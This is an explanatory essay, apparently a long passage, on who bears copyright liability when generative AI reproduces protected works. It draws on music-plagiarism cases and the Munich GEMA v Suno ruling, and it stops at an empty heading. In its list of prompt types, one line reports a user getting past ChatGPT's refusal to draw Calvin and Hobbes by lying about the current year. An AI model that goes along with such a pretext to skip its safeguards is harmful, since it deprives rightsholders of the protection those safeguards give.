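# Who is responsible when an AI model reproduces protected work: the user, the deployer or the developer

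## What does copyright law ask before it holds anyone responsible?

Generative AI models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, images, audio or video and then produce material of the same kind. Most of what they produce is new, but sometimes a model returns lyrics, a news article or a picture that closely matches a work in its training data. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and perform their original works, so a close match can infringe that right even if nobody intended it. It is hard to decide who, if anyone, is responsible.

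The legal scholar Michael Goodyear imagines a student named Shane who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the lyrics to a love song, in the Issues in Science and Technology essay *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (2024). Shane sets the lyrics to music, sings the song to his boyfriend and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. He does not realize that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's 2008 hit "Love Story".

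Shane is the user because his prompt led to the output. The developer is the company that chose the training data and trained the model, and the deployer is whoever runs the model as a service for others. Anthropic is both here, but different companies often fill the two roles. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, give the example of a firm that builds an application on Llama, whose parameters Meta released for anyone to download. That firm deploys the model but had no say in its training data.

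### Where the copying can happen

Copying may occur at three stages. A developer copies works into a dataset to train on them. The trained model may then store some of those works in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model may also reproduce a work as output when a user prompts it. Shane's upload adds one more copy, which is the easiest to attribute because he posted the recording himself.

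Storage inside a model is the least familiar of these, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). Under the paper's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation happens when a model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation in which the user set out to obtain the copy. Regurgitation is a sign that the model memorized the work during training, but a model can also memorize a work without ever regurgitating it, for instance because the deployer has put a filter between the model and its users.

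Infringement is a wider category than memorization. When researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion, it produced a grainy, slightly shifted version of a photograph from its training set, which is memorization. Another user had OpenAI's DALL·E 3 produce a picture of Darth Vader getting into a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognize the character, but no such photograph existed to memorize, so Cooper and Grimmelmann attribute the picture to the model's ability to generalize. It might still infringe, because US courts sometimes protect characters themselves. Similarly, lyrics that merely resemble Swift's might infringe without being a regurgitation.

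The user's prompt matters as well, both to how likely a copy is and to who seems to blame for it. Prompts fall into four kinds:

- A generic request names no work. Lee and colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" and got pictures resembling Indiana Jones. Shane's request for a love song belongs here.
- Some requests name the work, as in "elsa and anna from frozen".
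- Others supply part of it. For its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* gave GPT-4 the beginning of a passage from an article, anything from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model continued with hundreds of nearly identical words.
- The last kind aims to defeat safeguards. ChatGPT refused to draw the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes until a user lied to it about the current year, so that the strip would appear to be out of copyright.

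These distinctions are not always easy to apply. One user asked for "a golden robot which is not c3po" and received something very like C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. Lee and colleagues treat that user as innocent, though they concede that typing the name may have been enough to steer the model towards the character. In the *Times* case, OpenAI calls the newspaper's prompting misuse, but the complaint leaves open whether the prompts were meant to get the articles back. The *Times* therefore alleges regurgitation, and whether it was also extraction depends on the purpose of the prompts.

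### The questions, in order

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes, the US Supreme Court said infringement has two elements: ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of original parts of the work. In practice, courts have to consider more than these two elements.

**Is the material protected expression?** Copyright protects an author's expression. Anyone may use ideas, facts and the stock elements of a genre, so a court has to set these aside before it compares the two works. "Love Story" borrows from *Romeo and Juliet*, so if Shane's lyrics share only a pair of young lovers and a disapproving family with it, Swift has no claim. In the Lotz photograph, copyright covers the photographer's choices, such as lighting and framing, but not Lotz's face or hairstyle, which the photographer did not create.

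**Was it copied?** Two people who independently write the same words do not infringe each other's rights, but someone who has forgotten the original can still have copied it, as courts have held in music cases. Owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove that the alleged copier had a real opportunity to encounter the work, known as access, and then point to similarities that coincidence would not easily explain. When the lyrics come from a model, proof of copying depends largely on whether the work was in the training set. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner needs to find only one copy, whereas a developer who denies copying must show that neither the work nor anything derived from it got in. Developers often keep their datasets secret, though, which makes the owner's task harder, at least until a court orders disclosure.

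**Was enough taken?** US courts ask whether the works are substantially similar in their protected expression. The closest EU test is whether the protected elements remain recognizable.

A party may be directly liable, secondarily liable or both. A direct infringer is the party that made the copy, or that performed or communicated the work. US law does not require proof of that party's intent or knowledge, because the act itself violates the owner's exclusive right. If ignorance were a defense, owners would have to prove what a stranger was thinking, and careless copiers would do better than careful ones. Congress instead let courts consider innocence when they set the award. So if Shane's lyrics are close enough to Swift's and no exception applies, he is liable for uploading them, even if he acted honestly.

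US courts require volitional conduct, meaning that a direct infringer must be the one who caused the copy to be made. For the upload, that is plainly Shane. For the output on his screen, it could be Shane, who typed the prompt, or Anthropic, which ran the model, and courts have no settled way to choose between them.

Secondary liability is responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed, so it requires a direct infringer. The Copyright Act sets no standard for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that federal courts developed two forms. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, whether or not it knows of the specific act. Contributory liability requires intent. Lower courts used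 to hold a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. A company must now have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Much of the earlier writing on AI, including Goodyear's essay and the article by Lee and colleagues, assumes the older, broader rule.

Liability therefore depends largely on who counts as the maker of the copy. Anthropic's good intentions are irrelevant if it made the copy. If Shane made it, Anthropic is liable only if it meets one of the tests for secondary liability, and inducement seems hard to show when a company offers a general-purpose chatbot and tries to prevent copying.

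**Does an exception apply?** In the United States, the main exception is fair use. A court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. Lee and colleagues expect some outputs to qualify as fair use and others not to. A nearly verbatim output isn't transformative, which counts against fair use, while a loose remix of many sources may be highly transformative. In one of their examples, which is close to Shane's case, a user asks for an "animated sitcom about depression" and receives an existing episode of *BoJack Horseman* that he has never heard of. They count this as market harm even though the user wasn't trying to avoid paying, because he might otherwise have found the real episode and paid to watch it.

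The European Union has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair-use defense. The most important one for AI, in the 2019 copyright directive, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis in search of patterns. Rightsholders can opt out, except where research organizations and cultural heritage institutions are mining for scientific research. The exception covers copies made for the analysis but does not permit a deployer to reproduce the work for users afterwards.

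Whether developers may train on protected works without permission is a separate question from who is responsible for an output. Outputs can still affect whether training is lawful, because a model that gives readers the text of a book may replace sales of the book. Researchers quoted by Authors Alliance note that the absence of such outputs was a key factor in two 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The first US appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer in September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the startup Ross Intelligence had infringed by building a legal search tool from material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content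 Fight* reports, so the ruling's bearing on chatbots is uncertain.

### What an infringer owes

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025), a copyright owner who wins can choose between two kinds of award. One is the owner's actual losses plus any further profits that the infringer made from the infringement. The other is statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and depend partly on the infringer's state of mind:

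| Finding | Who must prove it | Award per work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary infringement | No proof of state of mind needed | $750 to $30,000 |
| Willful infringement | The copyright owner | Up to $150,000 |
| Innocent infringement (not aware, and no reason to believe, that the acts infringed) | The infringer | As low as $200 |

Goodyear's essay mentions the $150,000 maximum and suggests that Shane could owe tens of thousands of dollars. That looks like the high end on the facts given. Nothing Shane did was willful, so a court could award at most $30,000 in damages, and as little as $200 if he had no reason to suspect the lyrics. His position would be considerably weaker if he left the recording up after the song's owner complained. According to the committee report that accompanied the 1976 Copyright Act, even an innocent infringer pays something because a realistic minimum preserves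 the law's deterrent effect.

An infringer owes one award of statutory damages per work, however many times they infringed it, so Shane's 100,000 views do not multiply the award. All the parts of a compilation count as a single work. Infringers who are jointly liable share one award, but two users who published the lyrics independently would each owe a separate one.

For a developer, this way of counting makes the number of different works matter far more than the number of outputs. If a court held a developer directly liable for a single song, the range of damages would be the same whether the model had produced the lyrics once or a million times. For a thousand songs, the range would be $750,000 to $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was willful. In *Cox v. Sony*, a case about subscribers who downloaded thousands of works, the jury used this method to award $1 billion,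 though the award was overturned on appeal.

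## Can someone infringe by copying a work they do not remember?

American courts have held since 1924 that unconscious copying can infringe copyright. A composer who hears a song, forgets it and later writes the same tune has copied it, even if he sincerely believes he made it up. Psychologists call this lapse cryptomnesia. The music cases are a natural guide when the user of a model does not recognize the work it returns.

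### George Harrison and "He's So Fine"

The best-known case is *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (1976). Bright Tunes owned the copyright in "He's So Fine", which Ronald Mack composed and the Chiffons recorded in 1962. It sued the former Beatle George Harrison over his 1970 hit "My Sweet Lord". Judge Richard Owen heard the case in New York without a jury.

"He's So Fine" consists mostly of two short phrases, sol-mi-re sung four times and then sol-la-do-la-do sung four times. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, followed by a passage about as long as the missing repetition. Both songs add the same grace note (a brief ornamental note) at the same point, and their harmonies are identical. Neither phrase was new, but the experts on both sides agreed that the pattern was highly unusual, and Harrison's expert, Harold Barlow, had never come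 across it elsewhere.

Harrison described in detail how he wrote the song. He was in Copenhagen with a group that included the gospel singer Billy Preston when he slipped away from a backstage press conference, went upstairs and began alternating between two guitar chords while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna". The others joined in, and he developed the idea a little over the following week. The group then flew to London, where Preston made the first recording while Harrison went back and forth to the engineer's booth. The melody took its final shape in that studio, but Harrison could not remember who had come up with which parts. Owen thought Preston may well have composed the sol-la-do-la-do phrase and the grace note.

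Owen questioned Harrison at length, believed him, and concluded that neither Harrison nor Preston knew they were using "He's So Fine". But Harrison had known the song, which spent five weeks at number one in the United States, and Owen found the two melodies virtually identical. He reasoned that Harrison had tried out combinations of notes until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked". Owen inferred this from Harrison's familiarity with the earlier song and the closeness of the match, and he held that subconscious copying is infringement just as deliberate copying is.

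In *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1983), Harrison's side argued on appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, that six years was too long a gap between hearing one song and writing the other. The composers in earlier cases had heard the music shortly before writing their own. The court disagreed. Harrison admitted he remembered hearing "He's So Fine" in the early sixties and conceded that the songs sounded "strikingly similar" when a pianist played them at trial. The court distinguished a 1940 case that a composer accused of copying had won despite a near-identical tune. In that case, the themes were trite, the earlier song had had very little publicity, and the court hearing it believed the composer's denial that he had ever heard the song.

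Harrison's good faith reduced the damages. In *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music* (1981), Owen calculated that "My Sweet Lord" had earned about $2.13 million after allowable expenses. He separated its earnings from those of other songs on the same records partly by how often disc jockeys had played each one. He attributed three-quarters of the money, $1,599,987, to the tune and the rest to other factors, such as Harrison's words and fame. Owen said he would have awarded all of the song's earnings if Harrison had copied deliberately.

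Harrison did not have to pay the $1.6 million, for a reason unrelated to memory. His former manager, Allen Klein, had secretly made a rival offer to Bright Tunes while Harrison was trying to settle, and Klein's company ABKCO later bought the copyright and the lawsuit for $587,000. Owen ruled that ABKCO could not profit from this breach of its duty to Harrison, and ordered it to transfer what it had bought to Harrison for $587,000 plus interest. The Second Circuit largely agreed but told Owen to leave out some foreign rights. In 1991, Judge Cardamone noted that the damages were still in dispute more than 15 years after the ruling on liability.

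### Where the rule comes from

In *Fred Fisher, Inc. v. Dillingham* (1924), Judge Learned Hand held that someone can infringe by copying a work unconsciously. Jerome Kern's song "Ka-lu-a" had the same repeating accompaniment as "Dardanella", a recent hit, and the defense could not find the figure in any earlier popular music. Kern swore that he was unaware of any borrowing. Hand gave him the benefit of the doubt, partly because an established composer had little to gain from stealing an accompaniment and a good deal to lose if someone noticed. He still found infringement, writing that "Everything registers somewhere in our memories" and that it was no excuse that Kern's memory had "played him a trick". Hand thought it absurd to suggest that the plaintiff had suffered any injury, and he awarded the statutory minimum of $250 with no attorney's fees.

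Hand also explained that someone who arrives at the same notes as an earlier composer without copying them does not infringe copyright, although someone who unknowingly builds a patented machine does infringe the patent. Similarly, two mapmakers who survey the same coast will draw the same map, and each owns the copyright in his own. Independent creation of this kind is a complete defense. In a later opinion that Lee and colleagues quote, Hand said that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it anew would be its author.

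Harrison's side argued that liability for subconscious copying brings copyright too close to patent law. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a composer who worked independently still has a defense. It also cited the problems of proof that a good-faith defense would create, since a deliberate copier could claim not to remember the work.

### How owners prove access

A song's owner can prove that a composer had access to it by tracing a particular chain of events, such as the composer's record company receiving the song. Owners of published songs more often show that theirs circulated widely. Either way, the owner must show a reasonable possibility, not just a bare one, that the composer heard the song. If the two works are strikingly similar, the owner may not need separate evidence of access. In a 1959 California case that Charles Cronin comments on, the court inferred access because the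 two songs were virtually identical.

*Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton* (2000) shows how little evidence of copying can support a finding of infringement. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and their label released it only as a single, in 1966. It reached number 110 on a Billboard list of songs just outside the top 100. It did not appear on an album or compact disc until 1991, a year after Michael Bolton and Andrew Goldmark wrote a song with the same title. Neither man admitted having heard the original.

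The Isley Brothers had a circumstantial case:

- In 1966 Bolton and Goldmark were 13 and 15 and lived in Connecticut. Bolton already listened to rhythm and blues.
- Three disc jockeys testified that they had played the song on radio or television, including on programs that they said reached Connecticut.
- Bolton told Ronald Isley in 1988, according to Isley, "I have all his stuff."
- On a tape of the songwriting session, Bolton asked Goldmark whether they were writing Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful".

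The defense called three rhythm and blues experts who had never heard of the song, and produced copies of *TV Guide* suggesting that the television programs never aired in Connecticut. It also noted that the Copyright Office had registered 129 songs with that title. The jury still found infringement, and the award was $5.4 million. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the verdict but admitted that it might have decided the question of access differently. Cronin calls the opinion's tone "almost apologetic". The ruling is weaker authority than the size of the award suggests, because the court considered only whether a reasonable jury could have believed the Isley Brothers.

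At the time, the Ninth Circuit also applied the inverse ratio rule, under which an owner with strong evidence of access could win with less evidence of similarity. The Bolton court said it had never held that weak evidence of access calls for greater similarity, so on its reading the rule could only help owners.

The Ninth Circuit abandoned the inverse ratio rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). Michael Skidmore, the plaintiff, claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus", a song by Randy Wolfe. Led Zeppelin's guitarist, Jimmy Page, admitted that he owned the album containing "Taurus" but denied knowing the song. The jury found that Page and the singer, Robert Plant, had access to "Taurus" but that the original elements of the two songs were not similar, so Skidmore lost. He appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judge should have told the jury about the rule.

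The court thought the rule illogical. Someone who has heard a song a hundred times and written nothing like it has not infringed, yet under the rule his exposure counted towards liability. Judges had never settled how much similarity was enough, or whether the rule concerned proof of copying or the separate question of whether the defendant took too much. The rule also favored the owners of popular works, because those works are the easiest to encounter. Streaming increased this problem, since an owner can now show access by pointing out that a work is available on demand. Access can still help to prove that copying occurred, but it can no longer make up for weak similarity, which courts often measure with the help of musicologists.

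Four other circuits had already rejected the rule, and only the Sixth had joined the Ninth in endorsing it. The end of the rule matters for AI companies, many of which are based in California. If the rule had survived, a developer that admitted training on a million songs might have faced a lower standard of similarity for each one.

### Can anyone disprove a forgotten memory?

The main objection to the doctrine is that a defendant can hardly refute a claim of subconscious copying. Courts in the Ninth Circuit presume copying if the owner proves access and substantial similarity, and the defendant must then prove independent creation. An honest composer can only say that he does not remember the earlier song, but someone who had copied it subconsciously would say the same. Bolton offered the tape of his songwriting session to prove he had worked independently, and it became evidence against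 him.

This objection is persuasive when the evidence of access is as weak as it was in Bolton's case. It is less persuasive in Harrison's case, because he had heard a number one hit and then produced the same unusual sequence of phrases, down to a grace note. Coincidence was a poor explanation for that similarity, whether or not Harrison remembered the song. The problem seems to lie more in letting a jury find access on slight evidence than in the idea of subconscious copying.

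English courts accept the same principle but have been less willing to find copying on the facts. *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron* (1963) concerned "Why", a song by Peter de Angelis that resembled "In a Little Spanish Town" (1926). According to Sipio, Cason and Müllensiefen, the older song's publishers had exploited it extensively through sheet music, records and broadcasts. De Angelis denied copying it, consciously or otherwise. The Court of Appeal accepted that unconscious copying can infringe but required "some causal connection" between the two works. Lord Justice Willmer thought a judge could even have inferred deliberate copying from the evidence, but the trial judge had not done so, and the appeal failed.

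In *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), the High Court in London found that Ed Sheeran had not copied the hook in "Shape of You" from Sami Chokri's "Oh Why", either deliberately or subconsciously. The evidence that he had ever heard "Oh Why" was speculative, and the way he and his co-writers had developed the phrase pointed to other sources. A defendant can therefore win, especially if the writing process is well documented and the earlier song is obscure.

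### A trained model compared with a composer's memory

Lee and colleagues call the doctrine a surprisingly good fit for generative AI when the same party supplies both the model and the prompt. For example, a developer making sample pictures for its own website might type "ice princess" and publish the resulting picture of Elsa from *Frozen*. Like Harrison, the developer has drawn on a store of earlier works that it cannot fully inspect. It could also have checked the picture before publishing it, just as he could have asked more people whether his tune sounded familiar. Lee and colleagues concede that holding the developer liable may be unfair, but add that the ruling against Harrison was not entirely fair either.

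In some ways a developer has less reason than Harrison had to object to being held liable. A developer selects its training data and can search it for exact copies, whereas Harrison did not choose what the radio played in 1963 and could not search his own memory. Assembling a training set would also make copies of the works in it, while listening to the radio did not make a copy of "He's So Fine".

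A developer can therefore disprove copying more easily than a person can disprove a memory, but it is still difficult. If a work was never in the training set, the match must be a coincidence or have come in through the prompt or a connected search tool. Lee and colleagues compare a record of how an output came about to the work tape that the Bee Gees presented when a songwriter sued them over "How Deep Is Your Love". But finding altered or partial copies in a large dataset is hard. Some datasets that their makers believed were free of duplicates turned out to contain examples repeated more than 60,000 times. A court might also infer from a very similar output that the work was in the training set, even if nobody can find it there.

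Most outputs involve two parties, which makes the comparison harder. Shane, the student who asked Claude for love-song lyrics, has probably heard "Love Story". Suppose instead that the lyrics matched an obscure 1966 single that was in Anthropic's training set but that Shane could not plausibly have come across.

The music cases suggest that the model's exposure is enough, at least once Shane posts his recording. Claimants prove access to show that the new work came from the old one. Here the song went into the dataset, the model reproduced its lyrics, and Shane sang them. In English law, infringement requires a "direct or indirect causal link", as Lord Justice Jacob said in *Hyperion Records Ltd v Sawkins* (2005). The judgment against Bolton supports this too. Sony Music owed about $4.2 million of the $5.4 million, yet the dispute about access concerned only what Bolton and Goldmark might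 have heard. Nobody had to show that anyone at Sony knew the Isley Brothers' song.

If that is right, Shane cannot rely on independent creation, because his recording derives from the earlier song even though he had no way of knowing it. He would keep the defense if the lyrics had never been in the training data in any form and he had not heard them himself. But he would struggle to prove this because, unlike Harrison, he would have to account for a company's dataset, which he cannot access, as well as his own memory.

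A user's forgotten memories can also shape the result. Suppose Shane asked for ten drafts and kept the one he liked best. If it resembled "Love Story", he may have liked it for the reason Owen gave in Harrison's case, that part of him knew the words had worked before. Harrison chose in a similar way in the studio, keeping the version of the melody that he thought was a good performance, regardless of who had thought of it. The user's memory could matter if the developer's dataset turned out not to contain the song.

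Owen considered this kind of division of labor only in a footnote. He treated Harrison as the composer and called it immaterial that Preston might have written part of the song. This somewhat supports holding a person responsible for notes that someone else supplied, but the support is limited because Owen also thought that Preston must have known "He's So Fine". He did not have to decide what happens when the person who puts out a song has never heard the original.

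A hired composer may be the better comparison for the user. A record producer might commission a love song from a composer who, without realizing it, reproduces a tune the producer has never heard. If the producer releases the record, both can be liable, the composer for copying the tune and the producer for distributing it. The producer requests the song and the composer holds the memory of the tune, a split that usually also exists between a user and an AI model. The comparison also allows for different prompts, since a producer who asks for something just like "He's So Fine" is less innocent than one who asks for a love song.

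However, a copyright owner can sue a hired composer, and the producer can ask him where the tune came from and make him promise that it is original. Nobody can sue a model, so the composer's share of the responsibility would have to fall on the developer or deployer, neither of which saw the lyrics before Shane did. The closest human equivalent might be an agency that teaches a composer thousands of songs and then hires him out to millions of clients without listening to what he writes.

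The analogy to Harrison fails because he both heard the old song and wrote the new one, so Owen could hold him responsible without deciding which act mattered. With a model, the developer supplied the earlier works and the user asked for a new one, but neither composed anything. The music cases can establish that the output came from a protected work and that ignorance of the source is no defense. They give little help in deciding whether the developer or the user made the copy on Shane's screen.

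## How do courts and experts decide that two songs are too similar?

Once a song's owner has proved copying, a court must still decide whether the later writer took too much protected expression. American courts divide this work between experts, who analyze the notes, and ordinary listeners, who say how the songs sound to them. The courts have not settled how much of the decision to leave to each group.

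### The American tests

In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of taking several hits, including "Begin the Beguine", from Arnstein's own songs. Judge Jerome Frank of the Second Circuit told trial courts to keep two questions apart:

- Did Porter copy from Arnstein at all? Arnstein could prove this through access and similarity, and experts could take the songs apart for the jury.
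- If he did, did he take enough for the copying to be unlawful? That depended on "the response of the ordinary lay hearer". Experts could help the jury gauge how such a listener would react, but their own trained impressions did not decide the matter.

Copyright protects a composer's income, which depends on the public liking the music, so Frank thought lay listeners should decide whether a rival had taken what made the music valuable. He sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter.

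Ordinary listeners respond to all of a song's elements together. Two songs with the same tempo and instruments can sound alike to them even if the melodies differ, and they may miss a copied melody in a new style. The Second Circuit has since told judges to leave unprotected elements out of the comparison when a work mixes them with protected ones.

The Ninth Circuit gives experts a larger part in deciding whether the defendant took too much. Its extrinsic test objectively compares particular elements, such as melody and rhythm, after the court has set aside whatever copyright does not protect. Experts testify at this stage, and a judge can end the case if too little similarity remains. Under the intrinsic test, the jury decides without expert help whether an ordinary reasonable listener would find the songs substantially similar as a whole. The owner has to satisfy both tests, so even a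 favorable expert analysis cannot win the case without the jury's agreement.

For many songs from before 1978, the copyright covers only the sheet music that the owner filed with the Copyright Office, so the jurors in the Led Zeppelin case could not use the album recording of "Taurus" to judge similarity.

### What a forensic musicologist does

Forensic musicologists analyze songs for legal disputes, and each side usually hires its own. They write both songs out in notation, put them in the same key and line up the corresponding sections beat by beat. Then they compare pitch, rhythm, harmony and structure. They also search earlier music for the features the two songs share, because a feature found in many songs is weak evidence of copying and probably unprotected.

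The search for earlier uses of the same notes can matter a lot. Suppose an older song opens with the notes C D E F G E A G, all of equal length, and its owner complains about two newer songs. All three begin with five notes of a plain scale, which anyone may use.

| Newer song | Notes that match the older song | Matches left after removing the five-note scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C D E F G E D C | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
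| G F E D C E A G | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The first newer song seems closer to the older one until the expert excludes the scale from the comparison. The second newer song contains all three remaining notes, but three notes are almost certainly too few to protect.

The result also depends on the expert's choices, so two honest experts can report very different percentages for the same songs. If the scale in the first newer song had one extra C at the start, only one of its first eight notes would match position by position, although most people would hear the same tune. Experts therefore align the songs before counting. An expert who treated the first six notes, rather than the first five, as a stock pattern would find no matches in the rest.

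Courts also can't filter out every common element, since every melody consists of notes that nobody owns. They therefore protect an original combination of common elements, such as the pattern of phrases in "He's So Fine". The Ninth Circuit said in *Skidmore* that the elements must be numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, for the combination to count as an original work.

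### How courts have filtered songs

Michael Skidmore's case against Led Zeppelin rested largely on a bass line that descends by semitones in a minor key. The defense's experts testified that composers had used such lines for centuries. The trial judge told the jury that copyright does not protect common elements such as descending chromatic scales, arpeggios (the notes of a chord played one after another) or three-note sequences. The Ninth Circuit approved that instruction.

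The same court applied the principle to a short repeating figure in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). The rapper Marcus Gray, known as Flame, and his co-writers claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" copied an eight-note pattern from their song "Joyful Noise". The first six notes are the same in both songs, with the third note of the minor scale played four times and then the second note twice, in an even rhythm. A jury awarded $2.8 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her. It reasoned that the shared material was so basic that protecting it would come close to giving Gray a monopoly over the minor scale. "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" begins with the same run of notes in a major key.

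In *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024), the Second Circuit considered whether copyright protected a combination of only two musical elements. Structured Asset Sales, which owned a share of the rights in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On", claimed that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" had the same four-chord progression with the same syncopation, in which some chords arrive just ahead of the beat. The songs had different melodies and lyrics, but the company argued that the combination was original even if the elements were not. The court held that the combination was too common to protect and ruled for Sheeran without a trial.

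These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), in which Marvin Gaye's family won about $5.3 million and half of the future songwriting royalties from "Blurred Lines", a hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams. The family's musicologist presented a "constellation" of similarities between it and Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", including the hooks, bass lines and keyboard parts. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote in dissent that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that her colleagues had let the family "copyright a musical style". More than 200 musicians had signed a brief making a similar complaint.

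The criticism is persuasive on the music, but the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The majority deferred to the jury instead of comparing the songs itself, partly because the defendants had not asked the trial judge at the right time to rule that the evidence was insufficient. Perry's lawyers did ask, so the judges in her case could decide for themselves which elements to filter out. The success of a claim based on common musical elements can therefore depend on whether a judge or a jury makes the final decision.

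### The Munich court's comparison of six songs

On July 31, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled in *GEMA v Suno* that Suno, an American company whose AI model generates songs from text, had infringed the copyright in six well-known songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but no melody, into the model, which produced recordings that resembled the originals. Suno can appeal (PPC Land, 2026).

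German courts have no fixed measure of similarity for comparing songs. *Von der „armseligen Allerweltsfloskel“ zur „schöpferischen Eigenart“*, a study of German rulings on musical plagiarism from 1966 to 2020, identifies a recurring four-step examination in which melody is the most prominent musical factor. The study still describes the outcomes as relatively arbitrary.

The Munich judges first identified what copyright protects in each song. They set aside simple sequences of notes, familiar rhythms and the ordinary rules of harmony, and looked for the composer's free creative choices. They judged this by the perception of people reasonably familiar with music, and counted themselves in that group. They played all the songs and outputs in court and read reports by musicologists for both sides, but refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert.

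"Rasputin", recorded by the disco group Boney M., was the hardest song to filter. Part of its verse clearly resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", and GEMA's expert wrote out the original, the output and the folk song on three parallel staves. The court accepted the resemblance but still found the song original, because the writers had joined the folk-like verse to a new refrain with a quite different character. This reasoning is close to the American rule on combinations of common elements.

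The judges then asked whether an average music listener would recognize the protected elements in Suno's outputs. Under EU case law, a court looks for the creative details of the earlier work and does not weigh the overall impression of the two works. Even a small part is enough if it expresses the author's own creativity. The judges counted themselves among average listeners and checked what they heard against the scores.

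| Song | What the court recognized in the output | Differences it discounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Same key, tempo and four-part structure; almost identical refrain melody | No intro or closing section; one rising phrase arrives a bar and a half early |
| "Daddy Cool" | Verse and refrain that work as question and answer; very similar vocal rhythms | Some different notes in the vocal replies; simpler bass riff with a changed chord; different string lines |
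| "Rasputin" | Folk-like verse followed by a bluesy refrain; identical rhythm | Refrain melody partly at other pitches and in a different major key; most of the accompaniment missing |
| "Big in Japan" | Almost identical verse melody; same build-up to the refrain | Simpler chords and synthesizer riffs |
| "Forever Young" | Verse melody with one different note; same pattern of falling thirds | Doubled beat; simpler chords; no closing trumpet solo |
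| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | One short motif repeated over a bass that alternates between two notes | Some notes a semitone lower; extra bass notes; no sample of the 1949 recording |

The court discounted differences it thought a listener would barely notice. At one point in the refrain of "Forever Young", the original melody falls by a third while the output holds its note. Both notes belong to the chord underneath, so the change hardly stands out. The lowered notes in "Mambo No. 5" sounded to the judges like slightly inaccurate singing. Missing instruments mattered little because GEMA was asserting rights in the compositions, not the recordings.

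The court found elements of the original songs recognizable in all six outputs. It said there was no doubt about five of them but used milder language for "Daddy Cool". It also listed changed chords and notes in all six and called several of them simplified versions. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* goes further than these findings, describing the outputs as indistinguishable from the originals.

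The lyrics complicate the comparison because anyone who hears the familiar words of "Daddy Cool" is likely to think of that song, whatever the tune. GEMA had supplied the lyrics itself and claimed no rights in them in this case. Suno argued that the number of syllables and their stresses dictated much of the music. The court replied that lyrics influence which notes are stressed but do not determine pitch, harmony or tempo, and that the same text fits either a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

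That reply is convincing for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", where long stretches of melody match almost note for note. It is less convincing for the refrain of "Rasputin". The court conceded that the melodies differed there, but reasoned that the song was still easy to recognize because the rhythm was identical. However, the lyrics were most likely to influence the rhythm.

### Are the German and American tests the same?

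The Munich court also had to apply American law, because GEMA objected to copies that Suno had made in the United States while training its model. Part of that analysis depended on whether the outputs would infringe under American law, so the court compared the American and EU tests. It noted that American judges first identify protected expression in the later work and then ask how an ordinary listener would respond. EU law likewise requires protected elements that an average listener can recognize. The court concluded that the standards were identical and that its findings on recognizability also established substantial similarity under American law.

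The two approaches have the same outline, and the verses of "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" would probably satisfy either. In closer cases, the approaches can lead to different results. A listener may recognize a small borrowing without finding the songs substantially similar. The intrinsic test also compares the songs as a whole, whereas judges applying the EU test must look past the overall impression. An American jury might have reached a different verdict on "Daddy Cool", and an American judge might have filtered out more of its question-and-answer structure before any jury heard it.

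The procedure also differs. The Munich judges decided what was protected, listened to the songs and ruled themselves. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge who finds enough similarity under the extrinsic test must leave the intrinsic test to a jury.

### Can software make the comparison?

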